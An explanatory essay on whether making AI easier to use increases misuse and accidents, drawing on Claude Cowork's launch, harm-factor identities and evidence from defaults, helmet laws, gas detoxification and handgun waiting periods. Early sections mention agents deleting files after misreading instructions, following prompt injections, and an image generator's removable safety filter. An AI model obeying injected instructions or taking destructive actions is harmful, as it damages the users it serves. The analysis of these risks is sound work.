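# Does making AI easier to use change how often it causes harm?

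## Effort, capability and harm: what the question means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) train models that can do more. They also make existing models easier to use by cutting steps, lowering prices, turning features on by default or asking for the user's approval less often. Safety policy has mostly focused on new abilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which a developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and adds safeguards if it has. Making a model easier to use does not necessarily change its test scores, but it may change how many people use AI to do harm and how often ordinary use goes wrong.

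Suppose a company offers the same model through a technical interface that takes an evening to learn and through a single button. Would the two versions cause different amounts of harm? Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came close to running this comparison in January 2026. It already sold Claude Code, an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages) that programmers use through a terminal, a window for typed commands. Customers had begun using it for many kinds of work besides programming, so Anthropic added it to its desktop app as a tab. The announcement, *Cowork* (Anthropic, 2026), describes the new product as "built on the very same foundations" but more approachable. Simon Willison, a programmer who tried it on launch day, thought it was more or less ordinary Claude Code in a less intimidating interface (*First impressions of Claude Cowork,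 Anthropic's general agent*, 2026). At launch it was available only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, and four days later Anthropic added it to the $20 plan.

Anthropic warned users that Claude might delete files after misreading an instruction, and that it might follow a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in content the agent reads. It said these risks "aren't new with Cowork". That is fair about the kinds of accident, but how many happen depends on who uses the product, for how long and with what protection. Willison saw one difference that should reduce accidents and another that could increase them. Cowork came with a sandbox, a walled-off area that keeps the agent away from files the user has not shared, while Willison habitually ran Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. But Anthropic's help page told Cowork users to watch for suspicious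 actions that might be a sign of prompt injection, and Willison did not think it fair to ask that of people who do not program.

ChatGPT is an older case. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the interface OpenAI sold to programmers were "fundamentally the same technology", but that the public reacted to them totally differently. She acknowledged one small difference, which was that ChatGPT had some extra training from human feedback. Cowork had the sandbox, so in both cases anyone who wants to measure the effect of ease alone has to separate it from other changes.

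### The terms

Friction is anything that adds time, steps, money, skill or attention to an action without making it impossible. Capability is the most a user can get a system to do, given whatever effort it takes. The two are easy to confuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had a safety filter that users could disable by removing a few lines of code. For anyone able to edit a file, the filter added a step but didn't limit what the model could produce.

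Steps like that are the most visible kind of friction. Money is another, though *Personhood credentials* (2024) notes that models have become cheaper at every level of capability, and Anderljung and Hazell put the price of 750 words from one OpenAI model at a fifth of a cent. Time includes deliberate waiting periods as well as slow work. Skill is what the user has to know beforehand, such as how to work in a terminal. Friction can also take the form of attention, which Amazon's One-Click button saves the shopper. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, describe the button as removing useful pauses from shopping, which can lead to impulsive purchases. The risk of being identified fits the definition less neatly, since it requires nothing from the user up front. But an offender spends time and money on hiding, and an identity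 check at sign-up makes hiding take more of both.

Harm is misuse if the user intends it and an accident otherwise. Anderljung and Hazell also exclude accidents and incompetent use from misuse. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the attacker intends the harm but the person running the agent does not. It counts as an accident here because the definition depends on the user's intention.

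Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, measured in sessions, actions or hours. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The rate can fall while the total number of harmful events rises. If a redesign halves the harmful events per thousand sessions but brings in ten times as many sessions, there are five times as many harmful events.

Displacement occurs when offenders who are blocked from a harmful act switch to another tool, place, time or method to commit it. Offenders may also switch from a harder tool to one that has become easier to use. The easier tool's records then show more misuse, even though total misuse has not risen.

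### Two identities

Two multiplications keep the accounts straight:

Misuse harm = people willing × attempts each × chance of success × severity

Accident harm = exposure × chance of error × chance that nobody catches it × severity

Both identities hold by definition, provided that each factor is an average over the cases left by the factors before it. "People willing" means people willing at the present level of effort, "chance of success" means successes divided by attempts, and so on. The identities therefore predict nothing until somebody fills in the numbers, but they show which factors a change in friction could affect while capability stays fixed.

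| Factor | Can friction move it at fixed capability? |
|---|---|
| People willing | Yes. Some people will do at low effort what they would not do at high effort. |
| Attempts each | Yes. The same evening or budget buys more of them. |
| Chance of success | Indirectly. Newcomers may be clumsier than the people already at it. |
| Severity of misuse | Indirectly, through the choice of targets and the motives of newcomers. |
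| Exposure | Yes, and probably more than any other factor. |
| Chance of error | Indirectly. The same model on the same task errs as often as before, but new users bring other tasks and vaguer instructions. |
| Chance that nobody catches it | Yes. Fewer checks mean fewer occasions to notice a mistake. |
| Severity of accidents | Yes, through settings such as which files the agent can reach. |

The "nobody catches it" row depends largely on permission prompts, which are requests for the user to approve an agent's next action. Removing a prompt removes a chance to catch an error, though that chance may be small because users pay less attention to prompts they see often, an effect called habituation.

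An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose a thousand people are willing to attempt a certain fraud, each tries twice a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500. The total harm is $50,000 a year. An easier tool then raises the number of willing people by half and the attempts per person by a fifth, but the newcomers are less skilled, so the overall success rate falls to 4 per cent. Attempts rise by 80 per cent, while harm rises by 44 per cent, to $72,000. Counting attempts alone would therefore give nearly twice the true growth in harm.

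As a hypothetical example of accidental harm, suppose agents take a million actions, one in a thousand is an error, and users miss one error in ten, leaving 100 uncaught errors. If removing some permission prompts doubles use and causes users to miss 15 per cent of errors, 300 go uncaught. The rate of harm per action rises by half, and the total triples.

Murray and colleagues use nearly the same four factors for misuse (number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, probability of success, damage per success) in nine models of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They call growth in the number of attackers times attempts per attacker "volume uplift" and growth in the probability of success "efficacy uplift". Friction would act mostly on volume. Because the factors multiply, they use logarithms to divide a rise in harm among them. No factor was the main driver across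 the nine models, and attempts per attacker never contributed the most. The explanations offered for the latter were that more attempts raise the risk of detection by the police and that attackers lack the infrastructure for more attacks.

That last finding is at most weak evidence against the idea that ease matters through sheer repetition. Most of the estimates came from a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values, and Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative. Their models also vary the AI's capability rather than its ease of use. They raise its score on hacking benchmarks and assume that attackers have complete access to its dangerous capabilities, so they leave out the difficulty of getting access. In two of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 lowered the expected damage. Murray and colleagues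 attribute this partly to a statistical quirk in how the language model stated its uncertainty and partly to its prediction that the tools of the time would hinder attackers.

### Where effort ends and capability begins

Skill is the hardest case for these definitions. Someone who has never programmed asks an agent for a working piece of malware and gets it. Read literally, the definition of capability files this under friction, since a person prepared to spend any amount of effort could have learned to program. But hardly anyone would call years of study an inconvenience. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to write the problem down:

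$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

What a user can effectively do depends on their unaided ability, the AI's ability, and the outside access they have while using it. This relationship isn't quantified, but it shows that a claim of amplification needs a baseline that specifies who the user is being compared with and what other resources are available. An agent gives a novice a new capability, while it saves an afternoon for an expert who could have written the same program. The same release can do both, so the number of "people willing" may grow because experts who previously didn't bother now do, and also because novices now can. Researchers can't separate these two effects by counting offenders unless they also record what those offenders could do before.

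In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and colleagues (2018) anticipated that AI could help novices cause harm. One of their scenarios involves self-aiming rifles that people can use without training as shooters. They also thought that cheap, scalable AI would increase the number of attackers, let each attack more often, and make some targets worth attacking that previously weren't. This last effect comes from lower cost alone, since attacks on those targets were already possible but not worth carrying out.

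A large enough saving of time raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a software maker will repair a flaw within a month. An attacker who needs a year to exploit the flaw will be too late. If the work takes only an afternoon, the attack becomes possible, even if every step was already known. A workable rule is to ask whether a determined expert with the older version would have got the same result in time for it to matter. If so, the change only reduces friction. If a deadline falls between the old time and the new, it is safer to treat the change as new capability.

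### The argument in four premises

The case that easier AI means more harm needs four claims:

1. People do more of what takes less effort.
2. This holds for harmful acts as well.
3. The extra harm is not merely displaced from somewhere else.
4. Better protection or milder harm does not offset it.

Among people who write about AI, the usual reference for the opening claim is Scott Alexander's essay *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009). Alexander had spent a few days in China and got round the state's internet censorship with a free proxy, as any Chinese user able to follow instructions could. He argued that the censorship worked anyway, because having to look up how to set up a proxy was enough to put off the merely curious. In another of his examples, shops offer a $200 rebate on an $800 television, knowing that many buyers will never send in the form. These are anecdotes, and Alexander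 says he knows of no unifying psychological theory behind them. Better evidence exists, above all on defaults, the settings that apply when the user chooses nothing. The essay contributes the claim that a hurdle that takes almost no effort to clear can still stop a large share of people. Alexander is in effect suggesting that effort elasticity, the percentage rise in attempts for each one per cent fall in effort, is high for small hurdles.

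In *Levels of Friction* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz ranks things by how hard they are to do, from those that happen automatically or by default, through those that are legal and everywhere, those that are available but annoying, and three grades of prohibition, to the physically impossible. He holds that friction is bad by default, and that most of it is paperwork and phone calls that stop people from doing things they ought to do. But he thinks some friction is useful. Job adverts and courts, for example, rely on applying and suing being a nuisance, which AI removes. His rule for antisocial acts is to keep them at least annoying, and more annoying than the useful alternative. Chen and Schmidt, who write about design, come to much the same view, calling it too simple to treat friction as uniformly undesirable. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a restriction may cut legitimate use by more than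 it cuts misuse, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Even a firm finding that ease of use raises harm would therefore leave open whether a company should make its AI harder to use.

Alexander's example weakens the inference from ordinary acts to harmful ones, because having to search for a proxy stops the casual browser but not the committed dissident. If most people who commit fraud or harassment are similarly determined, a few extra steps will not stop them. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) describe a curve of potential attackers, ranked by each one's net gain from an attack. More accessible fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) shifts the curve, so that more of them would gain from attacking. The size of the increase depends on the number of marginal offenders, who would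 act at the lower level of effort but not at the higher one. Chan and colleagues do not estimate that number. Mowshowitz's closest example is sports gambling in America, where participation rose sharply once betting apps and their advertising became widespread, but gambling mainly hurts the gambler, so it is only an analogy for fraud. He also expects people to respond slowly at first and then quickly, so seeing little change in the first month after a launch would not prove much.

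Displacement can be partial. If an easier tool records 80 more attempts, but people would otherwise have made 60 of them with another tool, the total across all tools rises by only 20. The company's own logs show the increase on its tool, but finding the net increase requires data from elsewhere.

The argument is most open to challenge on protection, because defenders get easier tools too. Chan and colleagues concede that cheaper fine-tuning could help states monitor or deter attackers. They argue that attackers still gain on balance, but admit substantial uncertainty about how offence and defence will compare as models improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes using AI to harden society's defences so that severe harm stays difficult to cause even with AI's help. Protection will probably keep pace with some harms better than others.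 Cowork's sandbox was released on the same day as its button, but a person whose likeness ends up in a fake image gets no comparable protection. The extra harm might also be milder on average, if the people whom a small obstacle used to stop are less determined than the rest.

The argument doesn't need the second premise for accidents, because nobody intends them, and more use leads more or less directly to more exposure. Displacement still matters, but in another form. Someone who gives an agent an hour of file sorting would otherwise have sorted the files by hand, and people delete the wrong folder too, so the agent's extra harm is the harm from its accidents minus the harm from those the person would have had.

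## How far defaults and small costs change behaviour

People are said to do more of what takes less effort, and researchers have tested this claim most thoroughly by studying defaults. Changing a default leaves every option open. For example, an employer can enrol new staff in a pension unless they object, or only if they apply, and either way staff can switch with a form or a phone call. If people knew what they wanted and always acted on it, changing the default would hardly affect how many enrolled.

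### Why people keep the default

People keep defaults partly to save effort. According to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), they may also take the default as advice from whoever set it, or treat it as something they already have and would give up by switching. Some people never notice that there is a choice, while others mean to make it but put it off.

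Putting off a change from a pension default can be fairly sensible. Choukhmane, an economist who studies pensions, found that an opt-out cost of about $250 would explain how often savers stay at the default. Earlier estimates were in the thousands of dollars. His is lower because, in his model, workers who save nothing now can make up for it later, so they lose less by waiting. Even $250 is a lot for filling in a form, and the figure presumably covers procrastination and inattention as well as time.

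In one online experiment, researchers asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and to say whether they would be organ donors there. Some people saw a preset answer, which they could change with a single click. When the preset answer was yes, 82 per cent agreed to donate, and when it was no, 42 per cent did. With no preset answer, 79 per cent agreed. A click takes so little effort that avoiding it can't explain much of the 40-point gap between the two preset groups.

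Defaults are imperfect evidence about friction because they can also act as endorsements. A company that switches on an AI feature for everyone saves users a step, but it also implies that the feature is safe and normal to use. Moving the same feature from a submenu to the main screen would save a step with less implied endorsement, so it might change behaviour less.

### Pensions: a large change that partly fades

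Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health-care and insurance company that changed its retirement plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to save had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator, decide how much of their pay to contribute, and pick investments. From that date, the company automatically enrolled new employees at 3 per cent of pay, in a money market fund, unless they declined. Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37 per cent in the earlier group and 86 per cent in the later one.

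On the same day, the company also began letting new staff join the plan immediately instead of after a year. That change doesn't seem to have contributed to the jump. Madrian and Shea compared two groups of employees hired earlier who differed in how soon they could join, and about 49 per cent of each group participated.

Paying people to save seems to raise participation less than enrolling them automatically. Madrian and Shea estimated that automatic enrolment would eventually raise company-wide participation by 25 percentage points. In an earlier study they cite, participation was about 10 points higher at companies that added 50 cents to each dollar saved than at companies that added nothing. That difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for other differences between employers.

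Participation more than doubled, but saving rose much less. Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76 per cent were contributing exactly 3 per cent of pay, a rate that only 11 per cent of participants in the earlier group had picked. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent. If non-participants count as zero, the average over all employees rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 per cent, an increase of about two-fifths.

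In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) asked how much of such an effect lasts. They studied nine American firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Earlier studies had mostly measured the contributions of people who stayed with the firm. Choi and colleagues also included people who left, and accounted for the employer contributions they forfeited and the savings they withdrew.

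On this fuller accounting, automatic enrolment on its own raised long-run saving by 0.6 per cent of income. The average over all nine firms was also 0.6 per cent, whereas the early papers' assumptions would have given 2.6 per cent. Nine firms is a small sample, but Choi and colleagues cite much larger sets of pension records in which people withdraw and forfeit money at similar rates.

The effect shrank partly because employees who had not been automatically enrolled raised their contributions faster than those who had. Choi and colleagues cite a similar result from Choukhmane, who estimated that for workers who stay with their employer, automatic enrolment stops increasing total contributions after the first year. The effect also shrank because people leaving a firm cashed out 42 per cent of their balances.

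If an AI feature is on by default, use could jump at launch, but some of the new users would have turned it on themselves within a few months. The default's effect is only the difference between actual use and what use would have been with the feature off by default. That difference may be largest in the first weeks.

### Organ donation: a large change that may not reach the outcome

The best-known evidence that defaults change behaviour is Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 comparison of 11 European countries. In four of them people had to sign up to become organ donors (opt-in), and in seven the law presumed consent unless they objected (opt-out). Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, give the average consent rates as about 15 per cent under opt-in and 98 per cent under opt-out. But the 98 per cent includes everyone who had never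 thought about the question. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out raised the number of actual donors by only about 16 per cent.

Since then several countries have switched to opt-out, so researchers can compare each country with its own past. Dallacker and colleagues did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds that a person became a deceased donor rose by about 2.7 per cent a year under either law, and the switch itself had no detectable effect. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of earlier research, is more favourable to opt-out. But it calls opt-out one factor among many and recommends investing in the health services that recover and transplant organs. Dallacker and colleagues object that the earlier before-and-after studies did not account for donation already rising. This is a serious objection, because when donation is rising steadily,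 it will be higher after almost any new law, even one that had no effect.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. The number of deceased donors rose by 7 per cent relative to the countries that didn't switch, which could easily be chance. The opt-out laws did not cover living donors, who mostly give a kidney, but their number fell by 29 per cent, a drop that is harder to put down to chance. In the paper's surveys and experiments, people under opt-out were more likely to think that deceased donors already met the need, and were less willing to donate while alive.

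England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out consent for organ donation in 2020. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that in England, the share of families who agreed to donation when staff asked them fell from 69 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2025. An evaluation for the government concluded that the new law was unlikely to have caused the fall. Public opinion of the health service also worsened sharply over those years. In the Netherlands, the paper reports, consent among all potential donors stayed at around 35 per cent. Neither country had the increase in consent that the 2003 comparison might have led people to expect.

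### The dispute over averages

Reviews that pool many trials usually report their results as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 results on defaults, covering 73,675 people, and found an average d of 0.68. For yes-or-no choices, this meant the share of people who took an option was about 27 percentage points higher when it was the default. The results varied widely, with 46 clearly positive, ten indistinguishable from zero and two clearly negative.

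Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people could take them as advice or as the existing state of affairs. They also considered ease, but don't report it as one of the factors explaining the variation in effects. Their average effect therefore gives little indication of how much saving a step changes behaviour by itself.

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) covered nudges more broadly, including reminders and clearer labels as well as defaults. Nudges change how a choice is presented while leaving people free to choose. The average effect across 447 results was 0.43, but the researchers also found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish successful trials more readily than failures. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias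 and got an average of 0.04. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections, all of which gave averages close to zero.

A later reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), disputes what these corrected averages mean. The models behind them assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around the average. An average near zero then implies that about half of all nudges backfire, and that most of those failures went unpublished. But the same published results would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. The data can't show which description is right. Replication Index also estimated a bias-corrected average for positive results alone.

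| Source | What the average covers | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 |
| Mertens and colleagues | All nudges, uncorrected | 0.43 |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges, corrected | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges that alter the structure of a choice, corrected | 0.12 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges, three corrections | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| Replication Index | Positive results only, corrected | 0.37 |

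The "structure" row is the most relevant to friction because it includes defaults and changes in effort. Its plausible range is 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence there undecided, which is much weaker than the claim in their title. Szaszi and colleagues are otherwise sceptical but exempt defaults from their doubts.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless. An example from Replication Index supports this. The largest effect in the collection, a d of 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished the dish and so got the same maximum score, which made the spread of scores very small and d very large. When the effect was measured in calories over the whole meal, d was about 0.8.

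According to Choi and colleagues, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) found smaller effects in trials run by government nudge units than in published academic studies, and attributed 60 to 70 per cent of the gap to publication bias. They excluded nudges that change a default, so their discount doesn't directly apply to defaults. The pension estimates, however, shrank mainly because people left, withdrew their money or caught up. Someone forecasting the effect of a new default on an AI product could reasonably start from the 27 points for immediate uptake, with a wide margin either way, and expect a smaller lasting change in use.

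### Adding a click to a chatbot

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested adding a small step before people could see an AI's answers. They had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Everyone could press a button to see which answer a language model would choose, but 53 of them had to press a second button on any topic where they had outscored the model in a warm-up quiz. The second button came with a message showing the model's accuracy and their own, and a question about whether they really wanted to see the prediction.

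People in this group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy barely changed. In mathematics they got 66 per cent right, against 67 per cent in the group without the obstacle. Collins and colleagues see this as encouraging, because people relied on the model less and did no worse. The result is more ambiguous as evidence about harm. The model got only about 30 per cent of the mathematics questions right, so if people had been copying it, looking at its answers less often should have raised their scores. Perhaps people were already ignoring answers they knew were wrong, and some said they had clicked only out of curiosity. But with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a change of ten points.

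The obstacle combined an extra click with a message that the AI was usually wrong, and the message may explain most of the effect. Several participants gave it as their reason for not looking. People in the group with obstacles also looked less often at the answers on biology, where no extra click was needed. Collins and colleagues suggest that a warning about the model on one topic lowered people's trust in it on the others, or raised their confidence in themselves. A designer who adds a warning to one risky feature might therefore reduce use of safe ones too. This is an early result, and the researchers used a model that was already old and deliberately made it worse on two of the topics.

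In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how 2,691 people judged effort on simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. The experiments did not add any friction. Participants who could choose whether to use a chatbot used it on 47 per cent of tasks, while a separate group predicted they would use it on 33 per cent. People expected the chatbot to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. On the easier versions it made them about 10 seconds slower, largely because writing a prompt takes time.

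People in these experiments seem to have responded to the effort they expected to save, which was very different from the effort they actually saved. If that holds more widely, a redesign that makes an AI product look easier could raise use even if using it takes just as long. Yu and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone. On later tasks, the first group chose AI 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for the second. This small push increased later use, whereas in the pension studies the gap between groups narrowed. But the AI experiment lasted a single session and the pension studies covered years, so it is not known whether the difference in AI use would persist.

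### Who moves, and what follows

A default's effect on the final outcome depends on what has to happen in between. After automatic enrolment in a pension, payroll deducts contributions every month and nobody has to decide anything further. Under presumed consent to organ donation, a person still has to die in circumstances that allow donation, staff have to ask the family, and the family has to agree. In England, families have refused in more than half of recent cases where consent rested only on the legal presumption.

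An AI agent's default settings are more like automatic payroll deductions, in that they take effect without any further decision by the user. If the default is automatic approval, the agent acts and an accident can follow. A secure default can prevent an accident in the same way.

Defaults also move people with weak preferences more than people with strong ones. At the company that Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment raised participation from 13 to 80 per cent in the pay group that had been least likely to join, and from 68 to 95 per cent in the group that had been most likely. Madrian and Shea also estimate that about 12 per cent of the new staff would have joined anyway at a different contribution rate, but stayed at the default of 3 per cent. These people evidently wanted to save but had no firm view on how much.

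Many people opt out of a default when they object to what it does. Choi and colleagues studied 21 firms that raised employees' savings rates every year unless the employees opted out. Only 43 per cent accepted the first increase, and 29 per cent accepted the third. The Dutch organ-donation law, which registered adults who did not respond as having no objection, had a similar result. Among potential donors in intensive care, the share registered as refusing rose from 16 per cent in 2017 to 39 per cent in 2025, while the share registered as agreeing rose only from 24 to 28 per cent.

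Defaults are therefore better evidence about accidents, which need no decision by the user, than about misuse. Someone who intends fraud has already decided to act, and the fraud won't happen by default. The second button in the chatbot experiment is a closer comparison, because it put a small obstacle in front of something people had already set out to do. But the participants lost nothing by giving up, whereas a fraudster would miss out on the money.

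## Which would-be offenders a small obstacle stops

Real crimes provide better evidence about offenders. Occasionally, a law or product change has put a small obstacle in front of a harmful act on a known date, often for an unrelated reason. Researchers could then count how many of the acts disappeared and how many took another form.

### People near the threshold

Suppose that a person commits a harmful act when the gain they expect is greater than the effort plus the risk:

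$$g_i > e + r_i$$

Here $g_i$ is what person $i$ expects to gain, $r_i$ is how much the chance of getting caught deters them, and $e$ is the effort needed, which for simplicity is the same for everyone. All three must be in the same unit, such as minutes of the person's time. The most effort the person would put in is then $g_i - r_i$. If the effort needed falls from an hour to half an hour, the newcomers, called marginal offenders, are people who would spend more than half an hour on the act but not more than an hour.

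The number of people whom a small obstacle stops can differ greatly from one harmful act to another. For example, 100 people might commit each of two acts when it takes an hour. Cutting the time to half an hour could raise that number to 300 for the first act but only 105 for the second.

Effort elasticity puts this difference into one number, $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{new attempts} = \text{old attempts} \times \left(\frac{\text{old effort}}{\text{new effort}}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

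With an elasticity of 1, a one per cent fall in effort leads to roughly one per cent more attempts. In the example, if each person makes one attempt, the elasticity is about 1.6 for the first act and 0.07 for the second. The formula is a convenient simplification, and real offenders may not follow it over a wide range of effort. It clearly fails when effort is near zero, because it predicts an unlimited number of attempts when only a limited number of people want to commit the act.

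The effort in the formula is the whole effort of the act, so one saved step can matter a great deal for a quick act and hardly at all for a long one. In this invented example, a redesign removes a step that took ten minutes:

| | Impulsive act | Planned act |
|---|---|---|
| Effort before | 15 minutes | 40 hours |
| Effort after | 5 minutes | 39 hours 50 minutes |
| Rise in attempts if elasticity is 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% |
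| Rise in attempts if elasticity is 1 | 200% | 0.4% |
| Rise in attempts if elasticity is 2 | 800% | 0.8% |

Each row uses the same elasticity for both acts, so the gap comes entirely from how much of the work the ten minutes made up. The elasticities probably differ too, because someone who puts a week into a fraud usually expects enough money from it that a small obstacle wouldn't change their mind.

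The studies below give the share of acts that stopped when a particular obstacle appeared. They didn't measure effort in minutes or money, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity.

### Motorcycle theft and helmet laws

West Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets from 1976 but did not punish those who refused until August 1980, when it introduced on-the-spot fines. After that, a thief riding without a helmet was likely to attract attention, so he had to bring one or run a higher risk of being caught. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, examined police records from 1972 to 1986 and found that the law had no visible effect on theft until the fines began. By 1986, thefts per thousand registered motorcycles had fallen to less than 40 per cent of their 1980 level.

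That amounted to about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts a year. If the thieves had switched to other vehicles, thefts of cars and bicycles should have risen by a similar number. Car thefts rose by 6,000, much as they had over the seven years before the fines. Bicycle thefts rose for two years and then dropped, ending more than 50,000 below where they had started, although a change in insurance may have reduced reporting. Even if all the extra car thefts were displaced motorcycle thefts, they would equal 6 per cent of the drop in motorcycle thefts.

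West Germany had no comparison group, but a general decline in crime can't explain the result, because all other theft rose by 21 per cent over the same years. Similar laws had similar effects elsewhere. In London, motorcycle thefts fell by 24 per cent in the year after the helmet law. In a Dutch survey, the share of people reporting a theft fell from 10 to 6.4 per cent. *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) also found fewer thefts.

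Mayhew and colleagues expected the helmet law to deter people who wanted a joyride or a lift home, but not people who stole motorcycles to sell, who would think to bring a helmet. Thefts fell so much that the researchers think perhaps most had been casual. That is plausible, but they had no records of the thieves' motives and inferred them from the fall itself.

Steering locks on British cars did much less to reduce theft at first. According to *Step 49*, part of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's manual for crime analysts, new cars sold in Britain had to have the locks from 1970. New cars fell from 20.9 per cent of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed about the same because thieves took older cars instead. Over a longer period, the locks seem to have reduced theft for temporary use. Much of the difference between the two cases is probably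 because an old car is a far better substitute for a new one than a bicycle is for a motorcycle.

### Household gas and suicide in Britain

Although suicide is not an offence against anyone, it is a hard test of whether people who are prevented from doing something find another way, because many people assume it is too deeply motivated for access to matter. During the 1960s and early 1970s, suppliers replaced the toxic gas piped into British homes with a safer kind. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries.

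Household gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in 1963, roughly 2,290 deaths, and almost none by 1975. The yearly total for all methods fell by 2,021 over the same period. On these figures, yearly suicides by other methods rose by about 270, roughly 12 per cent of the fall in gas suicides.

Other studies found a larger rise. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) attributed the drop in gas suicides to the change in the gas supply, but found that other suicides had generally increased, markedly in some groups. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies of policies that make a means of suicide harder to get. It calculated that other suicides in England and Wales rose by 28 per cent over about ten years. Even if that whole rise came from people switching methods, it offset less than half of the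 fall in gas suicides.

Suicides that did not involve gas may have risen for reasons other than displacement. British unemployment was rising at the time, and Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (1984), found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and non-gas suicides from 1955 to 1980. Two series that both drift upwards will correlate whatever the cause, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the view that non-gas suicides would have increased anyway.

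The evidence from other countries is less clear. Lim and colleagues' data show that total suicides rose after similar changes in the Netherlands, Belgium, West Germany, Japan and Australia. Household gas had accounted for a much smaller share of suicides in those countries, so removing that method could not have lowered the total by much. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), argue that an unrelated rise in other suicides hid the benefit in the Netherlands and Scotland. Lim and colleagues also compared 29 restrictions and found that larger falls in suicides by the restricted method were not associated with larger rises in suicides by other methods. However, the comparison did not adjust for earlier trends, and suicides by other methods varied so much from case to case that it could have missed moderate displacement.

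Making an AI product easier to use resembles making a means of harm more available. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in England and Wales and in Taiwan when a new means of suicide spread. Counting men and women separately in each period, total suicides rose in five of the six groups. In most of them, the new means accounted for nearly all of the increase, so these suicides mostly added to those by other means instead of replacing them.

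### Waiting for a handgun

Some American states make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and taking it home. These laws delay gun ownership without preventing it, so of all these obstacles they are the closest to pure friction. The delay could prevent a killing if the buyer's anger passes before the wait ends.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. It compares the change in gun deaths in states that altered their law with the change in other states over the same years, allowing for background checks, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. Waiting periods were associated with 17 per cent fewer gun homicides, with a wide margin of error, from about 5 to 28 per cent.

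States that choose a waiting period may also be taking other steps to reduce violence. Luca and colleagues therefore separately analysed 1990 to 1998, when a federal law, the Brady Act, imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one. They again estimated a 17 per cent fall in gun homicides. Homicides without a gun did not rise detectably in either analysis. In the fullest model for the whole period, a rise of more than about 4 per cent is unlikely, and a rise of that size would offset only around a tenth of the fall in gun homicides.

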